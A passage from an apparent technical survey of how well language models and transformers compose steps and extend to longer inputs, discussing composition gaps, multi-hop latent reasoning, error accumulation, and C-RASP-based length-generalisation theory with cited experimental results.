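The compositional structure is the same in every layout, so it cannot explain these differences. Rearranging the cells turns the random layout into the row layout, and the ideal table has size 40 in both. The same method, comparing two inputs that differ in one letter and noting which cells change, also works for every layout. The scores therefore depend heavily on where the cells are. In text, the cells of a row are next to each other, while those of a column are spread across four lines. The lower scores for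 shuffled rows suggest that most models were also biased toward answers in which the first letter controls the first row.

Xu and colleagues call this reliance on order a deficiency in compositionality. That is fair as a description of robustness, since a model that fully understood the structure would find it in any layout. But a score near zero on random cells doesn't show that a model cannot combine parts. It may have failed to discover which parts go together, or it may not have tried to write a short program. On random cells, o3-mini averaged 0.07 errors in 16 examples, with a table of size 318. It had essentially written a correct list, which reproduces the data but scores almost nothing. Asking for the shortest program would help to show whether a model couldn't find a short one or didn't try.

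Lack of programming skill is an unlikely explanation. When Xu and colleagues described the rules for random cells in plain English, the four models they tested wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time.

They also ran a more conventional test, giving models 8 of the 16 examples and asking for the outputs of unseen inputs. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 53% of the time on columns and 30% on random cells, although its programs scored zero on both. It sometimes produced a correct new combination even though it did not, and perhaps could not, state the rule compactly. This test is also largely free of combination leakage, because the researchers generated new mappings between letters and cells that are very unlikely to have appeared in pretraining data. Invented data can therefore limit leakage even in a test that holds out combinations.

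## Chaining steps and telling failed composition from accumulated error

SCAN, COGS and similar datasets combine words or rules. A tester can also combine whole problems that a model already solves, so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. A model that fails the combined problem may be unable to put the parts together, or it may have made an error in one of them. Longer chains give more chances for such errors, so a low score does not show which happened.

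### From two problems to one

The answer to the problem about Mia's pencils is 19. Problem B is: "A shop sharpens 12 pencils at 3 cents each. What does it charge?" To chain them, the tester replaces the 12 in B with "the number of pencils Mia has left", so the model has to work out the 19 itself.

Xiao and Zhao (2025), in *From A and B to A+B*, joined pairs of maths problems in this way and tested 14 language models on three datasets. They found that even a simple combination could lower accuracy significantly, although the mathematics stayed the same. *Scheherazade* (2024) extends the idea to chains of any length, made of GSM8K problems linked by conditions. The model can solve a forward chain in the order the problems appear, but in a backward chain each problem needs information from a later one.

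Some loss is to be expected, because the model now has to get two things right. Let A₁ and A₂ be its accuracy on the separate parts and A₁₂ its accuracy on the combined problem. The composition gap is

A₁₂ − A₁ × A₂.

If a model solves each of two parts with 90% accuracy, the product of those accuracies predicts 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% on the combined task. An observed accuracy of 60% would leave a gap of 21 points. An observed accuracy of 81% would leave no gap, even though it is 9 points below the accuracy on each part.

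The product gives the expected accuracy only if success on one part is independent of success on the other, but a model that handles one percentage problem will probably handle another. If ρ is the correlation between successes on the two parts of a pair, the expected accuracy in this example is 81% + 9ρ%. It ranges from 80%, when the model never fails both parts of a pair, to 90%, when it fails both parts whenever it fails one. The observed 60% is therefore 20 to 30 points below the expected accuracy.

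The tester must also measure each part in the form it takes in the chain. Problem B is slightly harder with 19 pencils than with 12, so A₂ should be measured with 19, or the product can be too high. Conditional links can make the product too low. If the text reads "if Mia has 18 pencils left, the shop charges 4 cents each, otherwise 3", a model that wrongly counts 17 instead of 19 still picks the right price.

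*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) avoids the independence assumption by counting the examples in which a model gets both parts right but the whole wrong. This works well if the model always gives the same answer to the same question. If its answers vary, the count can show a gap where none exists. For example, if a model has a 90% chance of success on each part every time it tries, it will get both parts right in 81% of examples. It will then fail the combined version of 19% of those, a "gap" of 15 points from chance alone.

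### Two-hop questions with and without written steps

In factual questions, each fact the model must retrieve counts as a hop. "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" has two hops, from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon, whom the question does not name, is called the bridge entity. A model that writes "The performer is John Lennon" has turned the task into two one-hop questions. If the model must give only the answer, it has to make both hops internally, which researchers call latent reasoning.

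Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models on invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". For 450 such triplets of person, spouse and city, training included the two-hop answer, both with and without written steps. For another 243, it included only the separate facts. When asked where the spouses in this second group were born, the models did well with written steps but no better than chance without them, although they recalled the separate facts almost perfectly.

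The order of the layers might explain this. A transformer runs its layers in a fixed sequence, so it can use Hay to look up a birthplace only if it stores that birthplace in a later layer than the marriage. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to store marriages in its earlier layers and birthplaces in later ones, but the model still failed.

The failure also depended on how the model had learned the facts. Models succeeded when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or when one came from pretraining. For example, after training on the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language, because it had learned who created Python in pretraining. Tests that used only invented facts would therefore have understated what the models could do.

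Tests on real facts can overstate a model's ability to chain steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" without retrieving the year, because her name often appears near "United States" in training text. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

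*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tests models on questions that combine real facts unlikely to occur together. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (he died at 86, so the answer is radon). The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning first.

| Model | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) |
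|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without this filler, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. The filler contains no information about the answer, so the model probably used the extra positions for computation. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt marked any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected. The scores also don't measure composition gaps, since a model may miss a question because it doesn't know one of the facts.

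*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish et al., 2026) removed that uncertainty by keeping a chain of facts only if the model had answered every link correctly as a separate question. It then tested the model on the chain with reasoning switched off. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly from memory. The product of their accuracies on the separate links is close to 100%, so the gap is between 36 and 63 points. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, all three models scored 100%. They could combine two facts in a single pass, but not reliably when they also had to retrieve the facts from their weights.

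Models seem to need scale even to combine facts given in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models of up to 8 billion parameters were given three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question about someone's birth year. None reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. When the facts are in memory, the difficulty may lie in passing the result of one hop to the next. Earlier studies summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a model often retrieves the bridge entity but does not use it in its later layers. Looped transformers might ease this problem by running the same layers again.

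### How errors accumulate

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and every step must be right, then the accuracy over n steps is

pⁿ.

A model that gets 99% of steps right will complete about 90% of ten-step problems but only 37% of hundred-step problems. If it gets 99.9% of steps right, it will complete about 90% of hundred-step problems and 37% of thousand-step problems. In both cases accuracy falls towards zero as problems get longer, even though the model combines its steps perfectly, so falling accuracy does not by itself prove that a model cannot compose.

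The shape of the curve is more informative. Under pⁿ, each added step multiplies accuracy by the same factor, p. In Detkov and colleagues' test with facts in the prompt, Kimi scored 99% at three hops, 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. The factors are 0.82, 0.72 and 0.50, so each added hop reduced accuracy by a larger proportion than the one before. At the rate implied by its three-hop score, Kimi would have scored about 98% at six hops. Accumulated error doesn't explain this decline, but a limit on how many hops fit into one pass through the layers could.

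The factor can also rise if some problems are easy at every step and others are hard. The hard ones fail early, leaving mostly easy ones, so the curve flattens. A curve flatter than pⁿ therefore does not prove good composition either.

### DecompSR's separate controls

*DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) presents a test in which the length of the chain and several other features can be varied independently. Each problem describes the positions of objects on a grid, one pair at a time, and asks for the direction from one object to another. The length of the chain, or number of hops, is the number of statements the model must combine. The tester can also change the objects' names or the language, add irrelevant statements, shuffle the statements, or replace direction words with nonsense words that the prompt introduces through examples.

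The table gives accuracy in per cent for two OpenAI models. The second column shows what 99% per hop would produce.

| Hops | 0.99ⁿ | GPT-4o, in order | o4-mini, in order | o4-mini, with distractors | o4-mini, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 98 | 57 | 89 | 87 | 86 |
| 10 | 90 | 24 | 80 | 73 | 65 |
| 50 | 61 | 18 | 69 | 39 | 16 |
| 100 | 37 | 14 | 39 | 20 | 7 |

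GPT-4o wrote only about six tokens per answer, so its column mostly measures latent reasoning. o4-mini, which reasons before answering, used about 2,300 tokens on ten-hop problems.

With the statements in order, o4-mini's score at 100 hops is close to what a 1% error rate per hop would produce. Shuffling the statements cut its 50-hop score from 69% to 16% without changing the directions it had to combine, so much of the added difficulty must come from finding the next relevant statement. A tester who used only shuffled stories could easily mistake this search problem for an inability to combine directions.

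The sharp drop between one and two hops needs another explanation, and the wording of the problems may be part of it. In one story, XIG is at XJE's 6 o'clock, and XEL is above and slightly to the right of XIG. The listed answer is that XEL is directly to the right of XJE, but DeepSeek-R1 answered "upper-right". The listed answer is correct only if every statement describes a move of exactly one grid cell. The Swedish and Hindi prompts, which are translations of the English one, do not state this convention, although a model could infer it from the worked examples. Without it, the answer is undetermined whenever two moves partly cancel out. If all eight directions are equally likely, that happens in three sevenths of two-hop stories, or 43%. GPT-4o scored 57%, which matches the remaining share, though this may be a coincidence.

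McPheat and colleagues counted "cannot be determined" as wrong, because a logic program found a unique answer to every problem. But that program has the one-cell rule built in. OpenAI's o1 often declined to answer when given five worked examples, and scored 4% on shuffled ten-hop problems, well below the 12.5% expected from picking one of eight directions at random. Its score reflects how often it abstained as well as its inability to solve the problems.

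In the other controls, new object names made little difference, but nonsense direction words lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 99% to 51% at one hop and from 83% to 38% at two. Its two-hop accuracy was still above the product baseline of 26% (0.51 × 0.51). GPT-4o scored 37% at one hop and 14% at two, almost exactly matching its baseline. The models had trouble learning the new words, but these results do not show any additional trouble combining them. McPheat and colleagues, however, take such results as evidence that models lack systematicity.

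In a further experiment, models only had to translate the statements into logical facts, which the logic program then combined. GPT-4o's accuracy was about 90% at ten hops, 80% at 20 and 60% at 50, close to 0.99ⁿ for n hops. At 100 hops it was 20%, below the 37% that this formula gives. GPT-4o could therefore translate most of the statements that it failed to combine on its own, although the program also supplied the missing convention.

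### Supplying the intermediate answers

A more direct way to rule out accumulated error is to give the model the correct result of each step. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, had a strong model divide each of 354 maths problems into intermediate questions, called milestones. They then tested six models in four ways, with eight attempts each time:

- on every milestone separately
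- on the full problem without help
- on the full problem with the list of milestones
- on the full problem with the milestones and their correct answers

In this study, a problem counts as a composition gap if the model solves every milestone at least once but never solves the full problem, even when given all the milestone answers. The gap is reported as a share of problems, not a difference between accuracies. It was the largest category of failure for every model, covering 33% to 48% of problems, or 24% to 37% after excluding cases that a language model flagged as grading or formatting errors. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts but failed the full problem eight times when given both answers. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved the full problem in six of eight attempts.

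Errors in the milestones cannot explain these failures. But Wang and colleagues neither tested the final step separately nor helped the model with it, because its answer is the answer to the problem. If that step requires its own insight, the model may have failed at one hard step rather than at combining easy ones. The researchers also selected problems that a base version of Qwen3-8B had failed eight times despite solving the milestones, so the percentages do not apply to mathematics in general.

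The same study found failures of planning. When Qwen3-8B was given the right list of milestones for 38 competition problems it could not solve directly, it solved 45% of them, compared with 13% when the list came from a different problem. The model often had the skills it needed but failed to select the right ones. Experiments with reinforcement learning can test whether training on the separate skills would fix this.

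*Ineq-Comp* (Zhao et al., 2025) found a similar weakness in AI systems that write computer-checkable proofs. These systems did poorly on inequalities built from simpler ones, even when the prompt contained proofs of the simpler ones.

### Computation graphs and the Apple puzzles

The debate over long chains predates these controls. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) tested models on multiplication, logic-grid puzzles and a dynamic-programming task, representing each problem as a computation graph. In long multiplication, for example, every digit product, carry and partial sum is a node, and arrows connect it to the values that depend on it. According to the summary in *Compositional-ARC* (2025), models were nearly perfect on graphs like those in training, but their performance collapsed when the graphs became deeper or had more branches.

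Accumulated error would cause some decline here, but not a collapse just beyond the training range. A model that solves 99% of problems with ten nodes gets about 99.9% of nodes right, and at that rate it would still solve 95% of problems with 50 nodes. A much larger drop suggests that the model learned procedures that work only for familiar sizes.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, applied the approach to reasoning models. It used four puzzles whose size N the tester can set. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of N disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involve jumping checkers, stacking blocks and crossing a river. The study compared models that write long chains of thought with similar models that don't. The ordinary models did as well or better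 on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both scored zero on large puzzles, which Shojaee and colleagues took as a sign of fundamental limitations.

For the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse is hard to distinguish from accumulated error. The shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves for N disks, so each added disk roughly doubles its length. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing the shortest solution without an error is 0.999^(2^N − 1).

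| Disks | Moves | Predicted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97 |
| 8 | 255 | 77 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2 |

This looks like a sudden loss of ability when plotted against the number of disks, although the chance of a mistake on each move never changes. To tell a real loss of ability from accumulated error, a tester would need to check whether the error rate per move rises as the puzzle grows, or restart the model from a correct position partway through.

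*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, raised three other objections:

- **Output limits.** A model may know the solution but have no room to write it. At ten tokens per move, 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens.
- **Unsolvable puzzles.** Some of the larger river crossings had no solution because the boat was too small, yet the scoring program still marked every response as a failure.
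- **Scoring.** The program accepted only a full list of moves, and the length of that list is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves but follows a simple rule, whereas a short river crossing can require a search.

The unsolvable puzzles are errors in the test, so any collapse that depends on them should be disregarded. The other two objections are weaker. The comment recommends accepting other forms of solution, such as a program that generates the moves. But many textbooks contain programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so a model could reproduce one from memory. Writing the program shows knowledge of the method, while listing a thousand moves tests whether the model can carry it out, and a model might manage only one of these.

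Later models have shown a similar decline on DecompSR, where the answer is a single direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than guessing on its shuffled ten-hop problems, but their accuracy dropped sharply at 50 hops and approached chance at 100. Answer length therefore cannot explain the decline, but the shuffled statements and the unstated grid convention may.

The AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP make it implausible that there is a general limit on how many steps AI systems can chain. When a proof checker can reject a faulty step before later steps depend on it, the chance of success doesn't have to shrink as pⁿ, where p is the chance that a single step is correct and n is the number of steps.

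## Which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs

Accumulated error lowers accuracy on long problems of every kind, but how well transformers handle longer inputs also depends heavily on the task. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to count using sequences of up to 50 numbers, and it was almost perfect on sequences of 100. Their transformers did no better than chance on addition and parity (whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s) once inputs were five tokens longer than in training. A theory developed since then predicts fairly well which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs.

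### Measuring length generalisation

The usual method is to train a network on inputs up to a certain length and test it on bands of longer inputs. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths of up to 50, 51 to 100, and 101 to 150. They chose each network's size and training settings partly by its accuracy on lengths below 100, so only the last band tests lengths that played no part in that choice.

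A network trained only on positions 1 to 50 would probably fail at position 51 just because it had never trained on that position. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues started each training example at a random position in a longer window. They counted an answer as correct only if every output symbol was right. Longer outputs give more chances for occasional errors, so accuracy can decline gradually with length even if the network has learned the right method.

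Measuring how well a transformer extends a task to longer inputs takes more than one training run. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained ten networks to add numbers of up to 40 digits, changing only the random starting weights. All ten were perfect up to 40 digits. On 100-digit numbers the best scored above 98%, but the others varied widely. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that repeated runs of a counting task split into two clusters, successes and failures, so the average may be a score that hardly any run gets. Accuracy can also swing during a single run, as *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports for addition. The median of many runs is a better guide to the usual result than the best run, which shows what training can achieve.

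### Input length, output length and number of steps

"Length" can refer to the input or the output. In the counting task, the input is always two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and only the output (2 3 4 5) gets longer. In the parity task, the input gets longer but the answer is always a single bit.

When transformers add numbers, the number of digits matters less than how far a carry travels. In 381 + 619 = 1000, the carry from the last column affects every other column. Random sums rarely have long carry chains, because an incoming carry makes a column carry only if its two digits add up to exactly 9, which happens 10% of the time. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues labelled the digits, so that 42 + 39 became a4b2 + a3b9, and found that networks could then solve random sums longer than those in training, whether they wrote the answer from the first digit or the last. On sums with the longest possible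 carry chains, only the networks that began with the last digit succeeded. A test that measured length only in digits would not have revealed this difference. When the researchers included carry chains of all lengths in training, networks that began with the first digit could also solve longer sums.

### The RASP-L conjecture

RASP is a small programming language, introduced in 2021, for describing what a transformer can compute. Each line corresponds to at most one layer, and programs cannot contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L is a narrower version. It can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but it cannot do arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to extend a task to longer inputs if

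1. a single transformer can represent the solution at every length,
2. a short RASP-L program expresses that solution, and
3. the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on them.

Transformers extended to longer inputs on four tasks with short programs: counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying a string with no repeated symbols. They did not extend on addition, parity, or copying a string with repeats, for which the researchers had no short program. To copy "a c d b", a network can look up the symbol it has just written and write the one that followed it in the original. This fails for "a b a a" because "a" occurs three times, so the network has to keep track of its exact position. The third condition also mattered, since the network did not extend at all when every counting sequence in training had the same length.

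The conjecture had two weaknesses. First, failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists, and RASP-L lacked the full formal definition that such a proof would need. Second, training may not find a short program even if a transformer can represent it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large network with random starting weights probably mixes many computations chaotically, so a task with a short program isn't necessarily easy to learn.

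### Comparing counts and checking parity in C-RASP

Huang and colleagues addressed the first weakness with C-RASP, a language built around counting. At each position i, a C-RASP program can

- check which symbol is there,
- combine true-or-false statements with "and" and "not",
- count the positions up to i at which a statement is true, and
- add, subtract and compare counts.

An extended version can also use nearby symbols and repeating patterns of positions, such as every second position. The program accepts the input if its final statement is true at the last position.

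Suppose the task is to decide whether a string has at least as many 1s as 0s. Three lines are enough:

C₁(i) = number of 1s up to position i
C₀(i) = number of 0s up to position i
M(i) = C₁(i) ≥ C₀(i)

On the string 10010, the program gives these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C₀ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| M | true | true | false | true | false |

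The last value is false, so the program rejects the string. The same three lines would work on 5,000 symbols, and so would a transformer that implements them. If attention spreads equally over all positions so far, it computes the share of 1s and the share of 0s. Both shares are counts divided by the same number, so comparing them gives the same result as comparing the counts, at any length.

For parity, a C-RASP program can also count the 1s, but C-RASP has no operation for dividing the count by two and checking the remainder. A program could accept counts that appear on a list of even numbers, such as 0, 2 and 4, but longer strings would need a longer list. The answer changes with every additional 1, whereas in the comparison task it changes only at the point where the counts are equal. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program decides parity, even with the extra operations on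 positions. Those operations do help when the string contains only 1s, because the count then equals the position, and the program only has to check whether the last position is even.

Another task outside C-RASP looks even easier. Given a string of a's, b's and a filler symbol e, the task is to decide whether the last symbol other than e is a b. A machine with two states can do this by remembering the latest a or b. Counting does not help, because the totals do not show which came last.

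### What the guarantee assumes

Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner eventually generalises to longer inputs on every task that has a C-RASP program. For each length n, the learner considers all transformers that are correct on every input of up to n/2 symbols, and picks one with the lowest, or very nearly the lowest, complexity. Complexity includes the number of layers, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention between distant positions. Once n exceeds some length N₀, every transformer the learner picks is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols.

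The proof works by elimination. Keeping complexity low leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

Real training uses only a tiny sample of the roughly 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits. It also does not minimise this measure of complexity or reliably reach the best solution. The theorem gives no value for N₀ and covers only networks with no position encoding or with one learned vector per position. Huang and colleagues also did not prove that transformers can never extend tasks outside C-RASP to longer inputs.

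The predictions have nevertheless held up well. Huang and colleagues tested eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Transformers extended to longer inputs on the 13 languages with programs but failed to do so on the other four.

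Transformers can represent parity, so the theory is not simply about what a transformer can represent. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports better results on parity, copying and addition from networks that repeat their layers more often on longer inputs. A transformer can also learn a solution that extends to longer inputs and then lose it with further training. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), a transformer trained with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, did best on longer inputs after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then got worse. Without weight decay, it peaked at 44,000 steps, with a 55% higher score on RULER, a benchmark for long inputs. Dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, substantially reduced the decline. Huang and colleagues' measure of complexity also penalises large weights, so their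 theory does not explain why weight decay hurt performance here.

### No general formula for the training length

To be sure of choosing the correct program among all those up to a given size, a learner needs training strings long enough to distinguish any two that disagree on some string. Two programs can agree on all short strings and first disagree on a very long one, and a learner that has seen only shorter strings cannot tell which program is right.

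*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program, even for programs with only two levels of counting, which count positions that are themselves defined by counts.

Their proof turns equations into strings. For example, 2 × 3 = 6 can be written as two x's followed by three blocks, each with two z's and one y, which gives two x's, three y's and six z's in total. With some extra marker symbols, a C-RASP program can check that every block has as many z's as there are x's. For any equation in whole numbers, there is a program that accepts exactly the strings that represent a solution, so it rejects every string if the equation has none. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient length, one could find out whether the equation has a solution by checking all strings up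 to that length. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every equation.

This result concerns the worst case. A sufficient length exists for every program size, and for simple programs that length can be short. Earlier work by Chen, Ma and Li gave computable bounds for programs with one level of counting, such as those that compare the number of 1s and 0s. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain why even successful networks fail on long enough inputs. For the tasks above, whose programs are only a few lines long, imperfect training seems a more likely reason for failure.

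They also found a restricted version of C-RASP with a computable bound. It can compare a sum of counts with a fixed number, as in "at least five a's", but it cannot subtract counts or compare them with each other. It matches transformers that round numbers inside the attention mechanism. For this version, the sufficient length grows exponentially with the size of the program, and in the worst case no shorter length is enough. For example, a program that accepts only the string of exactly n a's can store n in binary, so it needs only twenty binary digits to specify a string about a million symbols long.

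### A test for regular languages

Proving that a language lies outside C-RASP used to require a separate argument for each case. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that decides whether a regular language is in C-RASP, and it works for every regular language. The procedure tries to rebuild the machine that recognises the language as a chain of counters, each of which can use the results of the earlier ones. At each step it searches for a counter that stays within fixed limits and adds information. If the counters reproduce the machine, the language is in C-RASP, and if no such counter can be found before then, it is not. The running time is polynomial in the size of the language's syntactic monoid, a table of all the different effects that strings can have on the machine.

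Two of the languages tested look almost the same. One consists of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and the other uses ab and aabb. Only the first is in C-RASP, and transformers did better on longer strings from that language.

A running total that rises by 1 for each a and falls by 1 for each b shows why. In the first language, ab takes the total above zero and bbaa takes it below, so every valid trip below zero reaches −1 twice and −2 once. Whenever the total returns to zero, a program can check that it has been at −1 exactly twice as often as at −2. In the second language, both blocks take the total above zero, and the counts no longer identify the blocks. For example, the valid string aabbaabb and the invalid string abaababb both reach 1 four times and 2 twice.

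In a broader test, Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained transformers on 125 regular languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The transformers had no position encodings and had to report the state of the language's finite automaton after every symbol. Separator tokens kept them from just reading off the latest symbol. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond 50 symbols for languages in C-RASP, but collapsed soon after 50 for the rest.

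The researchers chose the network settings for each language by accuracy on the longest strings. They then tried up to 1,000 sets of starting weights until five runs were perfect on the training lengths, and their main results show the best of the five. The failures are more convincing because even this generous search found no network that worked on longer strings, but the successes are less representative of an ordinary training run.

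### A few long examples or many short ones

With a fixed number of training tokens, a developer can train a network on many short examples or fewer long ones. Suppose the task is to decide whether a string contains all 15 symbols of an alphabet. No string of 14 or fewer symbols does, so a network trained only on such strings could always answer "no" and be right on every training example. About three in a million random strings of 15 symbols contain the full set, compared with about 60% of random strings of 50 symbols. Getting 600 positive examples therefore takes about 1,000 strings of 50 symbols, or about 200 million strings of 15.

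Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, turned this idea into a bound for transformers that round all their numbers to a fixed precision. With high probability, the error on strings of any greater length is at most

ρB / (N × a(K)).

N is the number of training strings and K is their maximum length. B grows with the complexity of the task and the network, and ρ is a constant between 1 and 2 that depends on the alphabet. a(K) is a lower limit on the chance that a random string of length K is long enough to show everything the network needs to learn. When K is below a critical length C, a(K) is zero and the bound guarantees nothing, however many examples there are. Just above C, a(K) is tiny, so a small increase in K can replace an enormous number of examples. Once K reaches about C times the number of symbols in the alphabet,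 at least half the strings are informative. Increasing K further then helps little, and adding examples helps more.

Henry and colleagues tested networks on strings five times as long as those in training and saw the same pattern in three families of tasks, including the one with the full alphabet. They used ten random seeds and kept only runs that fitted the training data perfectly. More complex tasks needed longer training strings and more of them, while the size of the trained network made little difference. The constants in the formula are too large to use it for choosing an actual training length. The formula also doesn't cover tasks that need unlimited counting, such as comparing the numbers of 1s and 0s.

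### Chain of thought on longer problems

Without a chain of thought, a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those solvable with a fixed number of rounds of parallel counting and comparing. With a chain of thought, it can in principle carry out any computation, because it can write down intermediate results and read them back. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, asked whether this advantage remains when the chain must be longer than any in training.

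With a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, if a C-RASP program can produce every step of a chain of thought, the problem is provably still in TC⁰. The idealised learner therefore has no guarantee of extending to longer inputs on problems outside TC⁰, even with a chain of thought. For some choice of longer test lengths, it will keep failing however long its training inputs become. This result does not limit what a model can do at the lengths it trained on.

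Chain of thought in the right format can still let transformers extend a task within TC⁰ to longer inputs. For parity, Kraus and colleagues have the network alternate between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are 1s. For 1101, which has three 1s, it writes even, odd, even, odd, and the last word is the answer. Each step requires only reading the previous word and comparing two counts, and C-RASP allows both operations.

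Longer computations run into two obstacles that have already appeared in this section. The network has to find a particular place in its earlier text, as in copying a string with repeats, and it has to find the latest value of something, as in the task with filler symbols. Kraus and colleagues propose a remedy for each:

- **Signpost tokens.** Every position in the input gets its own label, and the network refers to positions by label. Longer inputs need more labels, so the vocabulary has to grow.
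- **Value changes.** The network writes "x: 0 → 1" instead of "x = 1", and only when the value changes. If x starts at 0 and the record has two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, x must now be 1. The network can work this out by counting, without finding the latest entry.

They proved that with both, the idealised learner can extend any computation to longer inputs, using a chain of thought whose length is proportional to the running time plus the input length. An unlimited vocabulary is impossible in practice, but a real model needs only enough labels to fill its limited context window. Choosing the starting labels at random during training ensures that the network is trained on all of them.

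The researchers trained small transformers on problems up to length 30 and tested them up to length 60. Recording value changes let the models solve parity problems up to length 60, which they failed to do with an ordinary chain of thought. Signposts helped them evaluate logical formulas and track five objects through a series of swaps. Combining signposts with recorded value changes worked best on the swaps. These results come from the best three of seven seeds, which the researchers selected partly by accuracy on longer problems.

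They also tried the remedies in prompts for three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Numbered signposts generally improved accuracy, and more so on longer problems. In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables in code without writing any reasoning. Adding comments such as "node_b: 1 -> 0" raised accuracy for all three models. These comments also repeat the new value, which might help by itself. Testing comments that gave only the new value would have shown how much of the improvement came from recording the change.

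## Training models from scratch to control what they have seen

A researcher who trains a model from scratch knows every example in its training data, so they can rule out contamination and combination leakage. But such a model usually learns a single artificial task and is not trained on ordinary language, where a word mostly keeps its meaning from one sentence to the next. Its failures therefore may not carry over to a model pretrained on a large body of text.

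### Two operations on strings of letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) built DataAlchemy, which generates puzzles about strings of two to six letters. The main puzzles use two operations, rotation and shift. Rotation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Most puzzles give a string and two operations, and the model must write the intermediate string before the answer.

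| Operations | Intermediate string | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate, rotate | NCCYR | APPLE |
| Rotate, shift | NCCYR | CCYRN |
| Shift, rotate | PPLEA | CCYRN |
| Shift, shift | PPLEA | PLEAP |

In the task tests, a model trains on some of these pairs and is tested on others. An output is an exact match only if both the intermediate string and the answer are correct. Edit distance measures how far the output is from the correct text, and is 0 when the two are identical.

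| Test | Example | Exact match (%) | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair | Rotate-rotate in training and test | 100 | 0 |
| New composition | Three pairs in training, the fourth in the test | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| One new operation | Rotate-rotate in training, rotate-shift in the test | 0 | 0.17 |
| Only new operations | Rotate-rotate in training, shift-shift in the test | 0 | 0.30 |

The new composition is the only case that tests compositional generalisation. In the last two rows, nothing in the training data shows what a shift does, so no learner could be expected to succeed.

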